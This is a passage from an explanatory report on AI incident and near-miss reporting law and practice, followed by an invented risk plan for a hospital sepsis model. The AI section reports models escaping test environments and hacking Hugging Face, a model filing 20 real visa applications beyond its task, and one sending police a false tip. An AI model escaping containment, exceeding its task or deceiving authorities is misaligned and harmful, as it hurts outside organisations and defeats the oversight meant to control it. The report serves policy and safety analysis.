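| EU medical-device regulation | incidents that caused or might have caused death or serious harm to health | national authority | 15, 10 or 2 days | yes |
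| SB 53 | critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | only dangerous deception by a model |
| RAISE Act | critical safety incidents | an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | broadly as in California |

Medical devices have the longest history of incident reporting and are the only products in the table for which the law generally requires reports of near misses.

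### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' cybersecurity skills when the models escaped from the test environment. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. By October, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of such escapes might have occurred over the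 summer. The range is wide because nobody had monitored the tests well enough to count the escapes.

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This fits the wording of SB 53 because, although the models broke into another company's systems, nobody was killed or injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

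Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Both sides can cite the Act's text, which defines an incident as serious only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Damage to a company's servers could count as serious harm to property, but it might not if the company repairs everything within a day and loses nothing.

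The Act also excludes the testing of models before they go on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A developer that wanted to keep a model's escape from an internal test quiet could reasonably argue that the model was still being tested. An authority could reply that the conditions became real when the model reached another company's servers, or that the model was a version of one already on sale. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not settle whether the exclusion covers such escapes, because a company may report out of caution.

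Notification also does not guarantee a thorough investigation. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of developers' lessons with the rest of the industry. The investigations in the Hugging Face case were voluntary and limited. They produced specific lessons but left important questions unanswered.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

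In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several more incidents. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

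In risk management terms, this was a near miss. The applications could have wasted officials' time or created false records, but they were incomplete and went no further. A plan for the test should have covered what the model would do if the practice form was unavailable, by applying the guide word "no data" to the test environment. Blocking the model's access to every website except the practice one would have been a simple safeguard.

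In another incident, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours also depend on what the developer knows. Even if the tip had been reportable, a shorter deadline could have saved the police at most about a week, whereas better monitoring could have saved about two months. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. A plan should therefore set a separate limit on how long an event may go unnoticed, for example by requiring staff to review, within 24 hours, every outside contact a model makes during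 a test.

### What the US government asks for

Anthropic's disclosure prompted the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to announce that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the task force considers this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the government. Until that process exists, companies must report incidents without a set form, deadline or definition of an incident.

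On 16 October, NIST published ten practices jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These are voluntary and cover incidents in which AI agents do something their operator did not ask for, mainly during training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides the work into five stages:

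1. **Prepare:** give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, set severity levels for incidents and near misses, and run drills.
2. **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring itself works.
3. **Respond:** preserve the evidence and stop the activity.
4. **Recover:** verify and strengthen the containment before restarting the agents.
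5. **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents, according to Johnson. Following this advice would require developers to change their practice. METR's president told Congress in October that they rely almost entirely on AI for this job because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance also asks senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. A plan would therefore need to name the executive and state what information they must have before deciding.

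A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, for example with instructions hidden in a document, the agencies regard the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

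The visa applications were an incident under these definitions because the model went beyond its task. They would have been a near miss if the model had tried to submit the real form and a network filter had stopped it. A company that follows both its own plan and the federal guidance should record what happened and which safeguard failed, then add each label separately.

But the agencies do not describe the category consistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", although the guidance also covers actions that affect nobody outside the developer. A company relying only on the press release would leave out many of the events the guidance is meant to cover. The agencies have also left a common severity score for future work, so two companies could rate the same escape very differently.

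More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. Its listed next steps include updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### The case for mandatory near-miss reports

GovAI wants legislators to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that had been broken into, and developers that chose to disclose them. None of these sources is dependable. For example, a developer may stay silent, or a victim may never discover who broke in.

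A law that covers only harm also gives authorities very little warning. Suppose that models escape from tests ten times a month across the industry, and that one escape in 50 causes serious harm. There will be 30 escapes in the first three months, and the chance that none of them causes serious harm is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%.

An authority that receives only reports of harm would more likely than not hear nothing about the problem in that time. If it also received near-miss reports, it would learn of the problem within days.

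The argument for reporting near misses is strongest for catastrophic risks. Nobody wants to learn from an accident that kills more than 50 people, so close calls are the only acceptable source of experience. A single report can do a lot of good, as the warning about the approach to Dulles airport would have done in 1974. After OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, other developers looked for escapes of their own and found them.

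Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend beyond the developers of the most advanced models. People had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and about half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Some agents run on models that anyone can download and operate without involving the developer. Neither state law would require the operator of such an agent to report an incident, and the model's developer might never hear of it. Independent reporting, open to anyone who sees a problem, could catch some of these cases.

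CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) makes a related proposal to combine mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from members of the public. Under such a system, the law could require reports of serious events and leave reports of less serious ones voluntary. However, the companies with the weakest safeguards may be the least willing to report voluntarily.

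The research organisation Apollo Research proposes a different definition of a reportable event in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before a public release, the developer would write a safety case for national security risks. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it.

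This approach avoids the question of how close an event came to disaster. If the maker of the X-ray software claims that radiologists respond to alerts for unread images, finding that they dismiss nine in ten alerts weakens the claim, even if no patient was harmed. But the definition depends on what the developer writes. A vague safety case contains few claims that an event could contradict, so careful developers would end up reporting the most unless an authority rejected vague cases. A case written only before public release would also miss many of the 2026 escapes, which happened during internal tests.

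### The case against

The first objection is that nobody can define a near miss exactly. Competent engineers can disagree about whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable", and a company that guesses wrong could face a fine. Apollo Research compares the problem to reporting cyberattacks inside a company, where a narrow definition misses real attacks, a wide one creates needless work, and a complicated one wastes time while the attacker is still active.

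A wide definition could also produce more reports than the authority can handle. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent tests a month, and in one test in a thousand an agent tries something outside its task and a control stops it. If every such attempt counts as a near miss, the authority receives 10,000 reports a month, most of them describing a safeguard that worked. If each report takes two hours to read, the authority would need about 130 full-time staff for reading alone. Hospitals have already had more reports than people could investigate.

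Legislators could deal with much of this by requiring a report only when luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm. If that applied to one attempt in a hundred, the authority would receive 100 reports a month, which two people could read. Developers would still count the other attempts and look for patterns, as the maker of the X-ray software does with routine misses. The rule requires developers to know which safeguards they had and which of them worked, but not knowing this would be a more serious problem than the work of reporting.

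Another answer is to share routine lessons outside the formal reporting system. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to an authority about a qualifying event, while information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. Information sharing suits a weakness that many developers have in common and that has not yet caused an emergency. It works badly as the only channel because a company can withhold the information it finds most embarrassing.

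The most serious objection is that a report can be used against the company that writes it. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. These facts help to prevent the next incident, but they would be equally useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Making reports mandatory does not remove this problem, because a company's lawyers can comply with the law by sending a page that admits as little as possible, and an authority can't learn much from that.

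### Protecting the people who report

GovAI proposes that governments test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some protection in return for early and candid reports. Some invented figures show why this might work. Suppose a developer expects an honest report of a near miss to cost it $5 million in fines and legal claims. If it stays silent and the event comes out anyway, the cost is $20 million, but it puts the chance of that at only 10%. Silence then has an expected cost of

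0.1 × $20 million = $2 million,

so a company that considers only its costs will say nothing. If protection cuts the cost of reporting to $1 million, reporting becomes the cheaper choice. A government can also work on the other side of the comparison. Silence stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%, which is a reason to support GovAI's recommendation for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company that runs it.

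Existing laws offer only limited protection to companies that report incidents. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps a company's reputation more than its legal position, because the facts in the report may still support a claim against it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors can't get them through a records request, but the state can still act on them.

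The aviation system goes further. A separate agency receives the reports, names are removed, and people who report get a limited waiver of penalties. Only part of this would transfer to AI developers. Removing names can make a pilot's report anonymous because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and anyone who read about a model that filed 20 visa applications could soon work out which company had trained it. Removing names could still protect the engineer from the employer's competitors and the press, but probably not from the employer.

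The waiver would transfer more easily, provided it has limits. A reasonable version would protect a report only if:

- the event caused no serious harm and the company did not cause it deliberately;
- the company reported promptly and met a set standard for monitoring, so that it gains nothing by looking away;
- it preserved the logs, which courts and authorities could still obtain by the usual means;
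- it told any organisation that its model had affected;
- it corrected the cause, and somebody outside the project checked the correction.

These conditions matter to victims such as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, who had an interest in knowing what had happened to them. Protection that kept the facts from them would be hard to defend. Opponents can also object that a safe harbour lets a careless company escape punishment by filing a report. An authority could reduce this risk by refusing protection to a developer that reports the same uncorrected fault a second time, much as the FAA limits repeated use of its waiver.

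Who receives the reports may matter as much as the waiver. Unlike NASA, the EU's AI Office can fine the companies that report to it, so a developer has to treat any candid statement as possible evidence against it. The American practices involve NIST, which writes standards but does not police companies, as well as the NSA and CISA, which focus mainly on security. A separate body could receive near-miss reports, investigate them and pass on only the lessons, leaving the regulator to find evidence for penalties elsewhere. It would need the authority to ask for logs and engineers who can understand the reports, since an anonymous summary of a model's escape would rarely be enough to explain it.

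## A complete plan for a hospital sepsis warning model, as of December 2026

A hospital can write a duty to collect reports of near misses into its own risk management plan, even if no law requires it. Suppose a hospital installs a model that predicts sepsis, as Epic's does, and warns staff. The hospital, its staff and all the figures in its plan are invented, but results from real hospitals are given with their sources.

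### Scope, definitions and expected results

The plan covers version 4 of the model, for adults on the general wards, from its first silent test to its withdrawal. Every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's vital signs, blood tests and drug records to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it sends an alert if the score is 20 or more. The supplier writes the plan, and the hospital signs it too because many safeguards depend on hospital staff.

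The plan must specify one definition of sepsis, because every later count depends on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that ran the current version of Epic's model silently during 198,494 hospital visits. The study found 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. A hospital that changed definitions mid-year could see its count of missed cases more than double, or halve, with no change in the model.

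When sepsis starts is just as important. The definition that gave 5,832 cases counts sepsis as starting when staff order a culture or antibiotics, so any time that passes before someone suspects sepsis isn't counted as a delay. The plan therefore has reviewers set the start at the time when the patient's signs and test results first met the criteria. A case is "missed" if the model sends no alert within an hour of the start, and treatment is "late" if the first antibiotics come more than three hours after the start.

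The hospital has 40,000 admissions a year, 2,000 of them with sepsis. The plan expects these results:

| Patients with sepsis | Number | Late with the model | Late without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sends an alert (80%) | 1,600 | 16 (1%) | 80 (5%) |
| Model misses the case (20%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 56 | 100 |

The model also flags 10% of the 38,000 patients without sepsis, or 3,800. That makes 5,400 alerts a year, of which 30% are right.

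Staff treat 90% of the missed cases in time, but they would have treated 95% in time if they had never had the model, so relying on it causes half of the 40 late treatments. This assumes that the missed cases are no harder to recognise than the others. If staff who had never had the model would have treated 8% of them late, 32 of the 40 delays would have happened anyway and reliance would have caused only eight. Comparing patients with and without alerts can't show how many delays reliance causes. In *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm*, patients with sepsis typically waited 259 minutes for antibiotics if an alert had fired and 417 if it had not, but the patients whom the alert missed may also have been harder for doctors to recognise.

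The plan's estimate of false alerts is probably too low. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's model, at its best-balanced threshold, caught 82% of cases but flagged 19% of the other patients. At that 19% rate, the invented hospital would get about 7,300 false alerts, and only 18% of its alerts would be right. Many patients in that study went home from the emergency department. Those who were admitted from it were more like the patients in the plan, and for them the model's best threshold gave worse results, with 69% of cases caught and 36% of all admitted patients flagged. The older screening algorithm came closer to the plan's figures, catching 80% of cases and flagging 11% of the other patients, but only 178 of the patients it screened had severe sepsis.

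### A product that helps most patients and harms some

The model cuts late treatments from 100 to 56, which is a strong argument for using it. It lowers the chance of late treatment for a patient who arrives with sepsis from 5% to 2.8%. If nobody can tell in advance which patients the model will miss, every patient has a reason to want it.

But a criterion based only on the total would let the supplier ignore the 20 delays that reliance causes, even if a cheap safeguard could prevent most of them. ISO 14971 lets a maker weigh benefits against an unacceptable risk only when it cannot practicably reduce that risk further. The argument also fails if some patients face worse odds than others. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 patients take drugs that suppress the immune system. They often have no fever, and the model finds only half of their cases:

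| | Cases | Caught | Late with the model | Late without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed immune system | 400 | 200 | 22 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 1,600 | 1,400 | 34 | 80 |

The first group is slightly worse off with the model, although the total is still 56. If the hospital stops using the model for these patients and staff go back to treating 95% of them in time, their late treatments fall to 20 and the total to 54. Checking each group separately therefore also improves the overall result.

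The plan sets four limits:

- at most 75 late treatments a year in total;
- at most 25 a year that come from relying on the model;
- no more late treatments in any listed group than it would have without the model;
- at most 200 patients a year who receive unnecessary antibiotics because of an alert.

The first two limits determine how many cases the model has to catch. If it catches a share *s* of them, the expected number of late treatments is

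2,000 × [0.01*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)] = 200 − 180*s*.

The model does more harm than good if *s* is below 56%, and it exceeds the first limit if *s* is below about 69%. Reliance on the model causes 2,000 × (1 − *s*) × 0.05 delays, so *s* must be at least 75% to meet the second limit, and this becomes the pass mark.

The hospital must also decide beforehand what to do if a result is close to the pass mark. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a model whose developers aimed to catch 80% of cases. It caught 76%, partly because they chose a threshold that would limit false alarms. This plan would accept 76%, because its pass mark is based on how much harm the hospital is willing to accept. If the result were 74%, the supplier would have to improve the model and test it on new patients, and nobody could lower the pass mark.

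The plan's most uncertain figure is the share of missed cases that staff treat late, set at 10%. If it were 21%, late treatments would reach 100 and the benefit would disappear. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same chest X-rays with and without advice that they believed came from AI. When the advice wrongly called a cancer case normal, they missed between 21% and 33% of these cases, compared with 2.7% without advice. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed a finding, although some of them might have missed it unaided.

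Ward staff have more chances to notice a mistake than the radiologists did, because they see a patient many times and the radiologists judged one image. The radiology experiment also included only four wrongly reassuring results. Still, it suggests that assuming late treatment would double may be too optimistic, so the hospital has to measure how much staff rely on the model once they begin to see its alerts.

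### Safety levels and roles

The plan grades each function by the worst result that its failure could plausibly cause.

| Level | Function | Worst likely result | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | sending alerts, and showing "not scored" when data are missing | a patient dies because nobody acts | a silent test at this hospital, a reviewer from outside the project, and a safeguard that does not use the model |
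| Medium | sorting the nurse's list of alerts, and muting repeat alerts | a delay of about an hour | tests on saved cases before each release |
| Low | monthly charts for managers | a wrong figure that somebody can correct | ordinary software tests |
| Not allowed | ordering antibiotics without a clinician | a fatal allergic reaction | the supplier disables the function |

The separate safeguard is a bedside check every four hours. A nurse measures each patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure, looks for confusion, and calls a doctor if any result is outside fixed limits. The checks have to continue for patients with low scores, because they include everyone the model misses.

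| Task | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Own the risk | Dr Marsh, head of safety, for errors in the model | Dr Osei, sepsis lead, for late treatment and reliance |
| Accept the remaining risk | Mr Weiss, chief executive | Dr Grant, medical director |
| Answer alerts | – | the response nurse on duty, within 30 minutes |
| Switch the model off | Dr Marsh, for all customers | Dr Osei, Ms Lind or the site manager on duty |
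| Switch it on again | Dr Marsh confirms the repair in writing | Dr Osei only |
| Investigate events | first findings within 48 hours, full report within 30 days | Ms Lind, clinical safety officer |
| Check the work | an engineer from another product | the audit department, which reports to the board every quarter |

Alerts go to a response nurse because ward staff already receive too many alerts. Duke University Hospital made a similar choice, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. At the hospital studied in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses also received the alerts and passed about 55% on to doctors. Emergency doctors there could have 15 to 20 patients at once and might miss an alert that appeared only in an open chart.

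The limit is 30 minutes because these models give so little warning. Dutta and colleagues found a median warning time of 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of the detected cases it was less than an hour. An alert left unanswered for an hour would be useless to those patients.

The 48-hour limit comes from a worked example in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in which the contract requires a full analysis of causes within that time. Two days is enough to find a broken data connection but probably not to review hundreds of patients, so this plan requires only first findings by then. In the guide, a clinical lead can also disable the model's recommendations immediately. The invented hospital gives the site manager the same power because faults also happen at night.

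### From silent test to full use

The hospital introduces the model in stages, much as *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes for a model that predicts kidney damage. For three months the model calculates scores that staff cannot see. It then sends alerts on two wards, with written rules for stopping. Dr Grant decides whether the other wards may use it.

Three months include about 500 cases of sepsis, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest testing on 100 past cases in their breast-cancer example, but 100 ordinary admissions would contain only about five cases of sepsis.

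The silent test also shows how often staff treat patients late when no alert can influence them, including patients the model would have missed. The hospital needs this baseline to estimate how much harm comes from reliance on the model. Even with the baseline, it needs about a year of missed cases to measure the share treated late to within three percentage points.

New versions go through the silent test again. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose a monitoring scheme that gives each new version one of four results, which are approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. The scheme also raises an alarm if the version in use seems unsafe. If a new version fails while that alarm is active, the hospital has no safe version to use, so the plan requires Dr Osei to switch the model off. In their sepsis trial, Afdideh and colleagues rejected versions that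 caught less than 65% of cases, but they call their thresholds illustrative and say that real ones need a hazard analysis under ISO 14971. A model that caught 65% of cases would fail under this plan because it would lead to 83 late treatments a year.

### Three extreme situations

| Situation | Trigger | Fallback | Who may switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data outage | no blood results from any ward for 15 minutes | screens show "not scored", the laboratory telephones dangerous results, and bedside checks take place every two hours | the site manager on duty |
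| New patient group | any request to connect a new ward, or a shift in the data | no scores for the group until it passes its own silent test | Ms Lind |
| Surge in admissions | more than 30 alerts a day for two days | a higher threshold that the supplier has already tested, and a second response nurse | Dr Osei |

Laboratory outages are common enough to plan for. In November 2026 a technical fault kept family doctors in a Canadian province from seeing thousands of results (Connors, 2026, *Technical glitch prevented doctors from seeing thousands of lab results*). In June 2024 a ransomware attack hit a company that runs laboratories for London hospitals. A long wait for a blood result was one of the factors in a patient's death, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*.

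A warning model adds the danger that nobody notices missing data. The version that Dutta and colleagues tested can calculate a score when values are missing, and treats a missing oxygen entry as if the patient were breathing ordinary air. Suppose that without blood results, the invented model catches only 30% of cases. Leaving it on for one day would cause about 0.1 more late treatments than switching it off. Over an unnoticed month, it would cause about four more, so detecting the problem quickly matters most. If at least 60 results normally arrive each hour, 15 minutes would pass without a result by chance less than once in 90 years (a probability of e^−15 for each quarter of an hour), so the alarm will rarely be false.

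For the second situation, suppose the hospital takes over a maternity unit with 4,000 admissions a year. Dutta and colleagues found one case of sepsis among 1,397 maternity admissions, under the definition used to train the model. De Hond and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 cases. At the rate Dutta and colleagues found, the unit would need 35 years to collect them, and even at five times that rate it would need seven. The plan therefore excludes maternity patients indefinitely. A cancer ward with 100 cases a year, by contrast, could finish a silent test in a year.

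Other changes happen without anyone requesting them. Afdideh and colleagues compared incoming patients' data with earlier patients' data. Using batches of 500 patients, they reliably detected a switch to another hospital's patients. The invented hospital admits that many in under five days. A new group that makes up a tenth of admissions would be harder to detect. The method also can't detect whether the same signs have begun to mean something different.

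The surge trigger counts alerts instead of admissions because alerts rose in early 2020 even though hospitals had fewer patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43% because the share of patients with an alert grew from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses complained. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% a week earlier, so a daily count might have given a useful warning.

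The invented hospital normally has 15 alerts a day, and its response nurses can answer 30. If admissions rise by half and the share of patients flagged doubles, there will be 44 alerts a day. Nurses would leave about a third of them unanswered, lowering the effective catch rate to about 54%, which is just low enough for the model to do more harm than good. Switching to the higher threshold halves the alerts to 22, and the model still catches 65% of cases. Keeping that threshold in place would push late treatments over the plan's yearly limit, so Dr Osei may use it for only two weeks.

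Switching the model off is safe only if everyone knows it is off. If staff still take the absence of an alert as a good sign, they might treat 10% of all cases late. That is a rate of 200 a year, twice what it would be if the hospital had never bought the model. Every patient's on-screen chart therefore shows "sepsis alerts off", and the site manager phones each ward.

### Two completed records

The hospital counts every late treatment as an adverse event, even if the patient recovers, because usually nobody can prove that the delay did no harm. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths. A case that the model misses but staff treat in time is a near miss. The hospital expects 360 near misses a year. The two records below describe cases from autumn 2026.

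| | Adverse event | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sepsis | 3 November, 16:00 | 15 October, 01:00 |
| First antibiotics | 21:30, five and a half hours later | 02:50, under two hours later |
| Result | four days in intensive care, then recovery | recovery on the ward |
| Model | version 4, score 52 at 17:00, alerts muted since 09:10 | version 4, score 14 at 02:00 |
| What staff saw | no new alert, and a handover note that read "no sepsis alert" | no alert |
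| Who noticed | a doctor on an evening round | a nurse at the 02:00 bedside check |
| If nobody had noticed | next check at 22:00, six hours after the start | next check at 06:00, five hours after the start |
| Evidence saved | scores, input data, mute log, handover note | scores, input data, laboratory messages |
| Suspected cause | the mute | unknown |
| Priority | immediate | prompt, then immediate from 16 October |
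| Supplier informed | 4 November, 08:00 | 15 October, 09:00 |

The records include the score even when the model gave no alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians may be reassured when a model gives no alert, and that a missed diagnosis then appears in the records as a human mistake, with no sign that AI played a part. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure this effect, but recording the score takes almost no effort and lets a hospital test for it.

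### The adverse event changes the rule for muting

The patient had triggered an alert on the morning of 3 November. The response nurse found no infection and muted further alerts for 24 hours, as the plan allowed. At 18:00 a ward nurse recorded fast breathing but did not call a doctor. To check whether other nurses would have done the same, Ms Lind's reviewers read 40 handover notes from other wards. Of these, 22 mention the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well, so the problem is not confined to one nurse.

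They then examine the previous three months, in which the model missed 100 cases:

| | Missed cases | Treated late |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts muted | 15 | 5 |
| Alerts not muted | 85 | 5 |

If muting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 160 tries. Published evidence also suggests that muting makes a difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting with the second version of Epic's model, without local training, and the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger early alerts that look false, and muting then hides the later alerts that matter.

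The supplier uses the saved data to test a new rule that ends a mute after eight hours, or sooner if the score rises by ten points. The rule would have produced alerts for 11 of the 15 muted cases and added about one false alert a day. Dr Osei accepts this, and muting moves from the medium to the high safety level.

If a third of those 11 patients would otherwise have been treated late, the change lowers the expected number of late treatments by about 14 a year, from 56 to 42. But that estimate depends on five patients, one of whom prompted the review, so the figure in the file stays at 56 until the hospital has six months of new data.

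### The near miss reveals a missing test

The plan requires Ms Lind to check which data the model received for the second patient, even though the patient suffered no harm and the case could have been one of the 33 misses the hospital expects each month. The doctor had received the patient's result for lactate, a blood test that helps to show how severe sepsis is, but the model had not. On 12 October the laboratory had given the test a new code, and since then the model had treated lactate as unmeasured for every patient.

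With the lactate result restored, the patient's score is 27, enough for an alert. Dr Marsh then removes lactate from the silent test's data, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 70%. The outage alarm had not gone off because the laboratory was still sending all its other results.

The laboratory restores the old code on 16 October, after four days. The two reviews lead to these changes in the plan:

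| Entry | Before | After | How the hospital checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muting | 24 hours, medium level | eight hours or a ten-point rise, high level | late treatments among muted patients, each month |
| Handover notes | no rule | staff record vital signs and do not cite the absence of an alert | 40 notes a month |
| Outage alarm | all results stop for 15 minutes | also if any important test stops for two hours | the laboratory blocks one test in a drill each quarter |
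| Laboratory codes | changes need no approval | Ms Lind approves each change after a test | the audit department compares the change logs |

If at least five lactate results normally arrive each hour, the new alarm will go off by chance about once in five years. Dr Marsh also warns the supplier's other customers, since any of their laboratories could change a code.

### How long the fault could have lasted

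If the nurse had not reported the near miss and the model had stayed at 70%, the hospital would have had to notice the fault from its monthly counts. If missed cases occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) is the square root of the average.

| | All missed cases | Late treatments among them |
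|---|---|---|
| Monthly average at 80% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Monthly average at 70% | 50 | 5 |
| Standard deviation at 80% | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Rise in standard deviations | 2.9 | 0.9 |

A rise of 2.9 standard deviations is usually visible in a month, while 0.9 looks like an ordinary bad month. Over *m* months the expected rise grows in proportion to *m*, but the chance variation grows only with its square root. The late treatments therefore become as clear as one month of all misses when

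0.913 × √*m* = 2.89, so *m* = 10.

By then the fault would have caused about 15 extra late treatments, compared with one or two in the first month.

Under the plan, Ms Lind investigates if the model misses more than 47 cases in a month, which happens by chance about once in a hundred months. At a catch rate of 70%, the count has a 63% chance of passing this limit in the first month and an 86% chance of doing so within two months. A limit of eight late treatments would give about as few false alarms, but would have only a 7% chance of detecting the fault in any given month.

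Measuring the length of delays doesn't remove the problem. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of several Korean hospitals, patients with sepsis got stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner after the hospitals introduced a warning model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Poisson assumption fails when sepsis becomes more common. If cases rise by 30% in January, misses rise to 43 even though the model is working normally. The hospital therefore also calculates misses as a share of all sepsis cases, which should stay near 20%.

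The calculation also assumes that reviewers later find every missed case in the patients' charts. If they found only half, the fault would take two months to become equally clear. It would take six months if the hospital relied on voluntary reports and staff reported 17% of misses, the share of incidents that the English hospital's system captured.

Finding missed sepsis cases is the most laborious part of the plan, because 34,600 patients a year never trigger an alert. A computer search for cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure selects about 300 of their charts a month. Reading these at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. The search can still miss patients whom nobody tested or treated for infection, so reviewers also read 50 of the remaining charts each month, chosen at random. If they found no missed sepsis in the 600 random charts read over a year,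 the rule of three would put the true rate among patients the search did not select below about 0.5%, which still allows for up to 13 missed cases a month.
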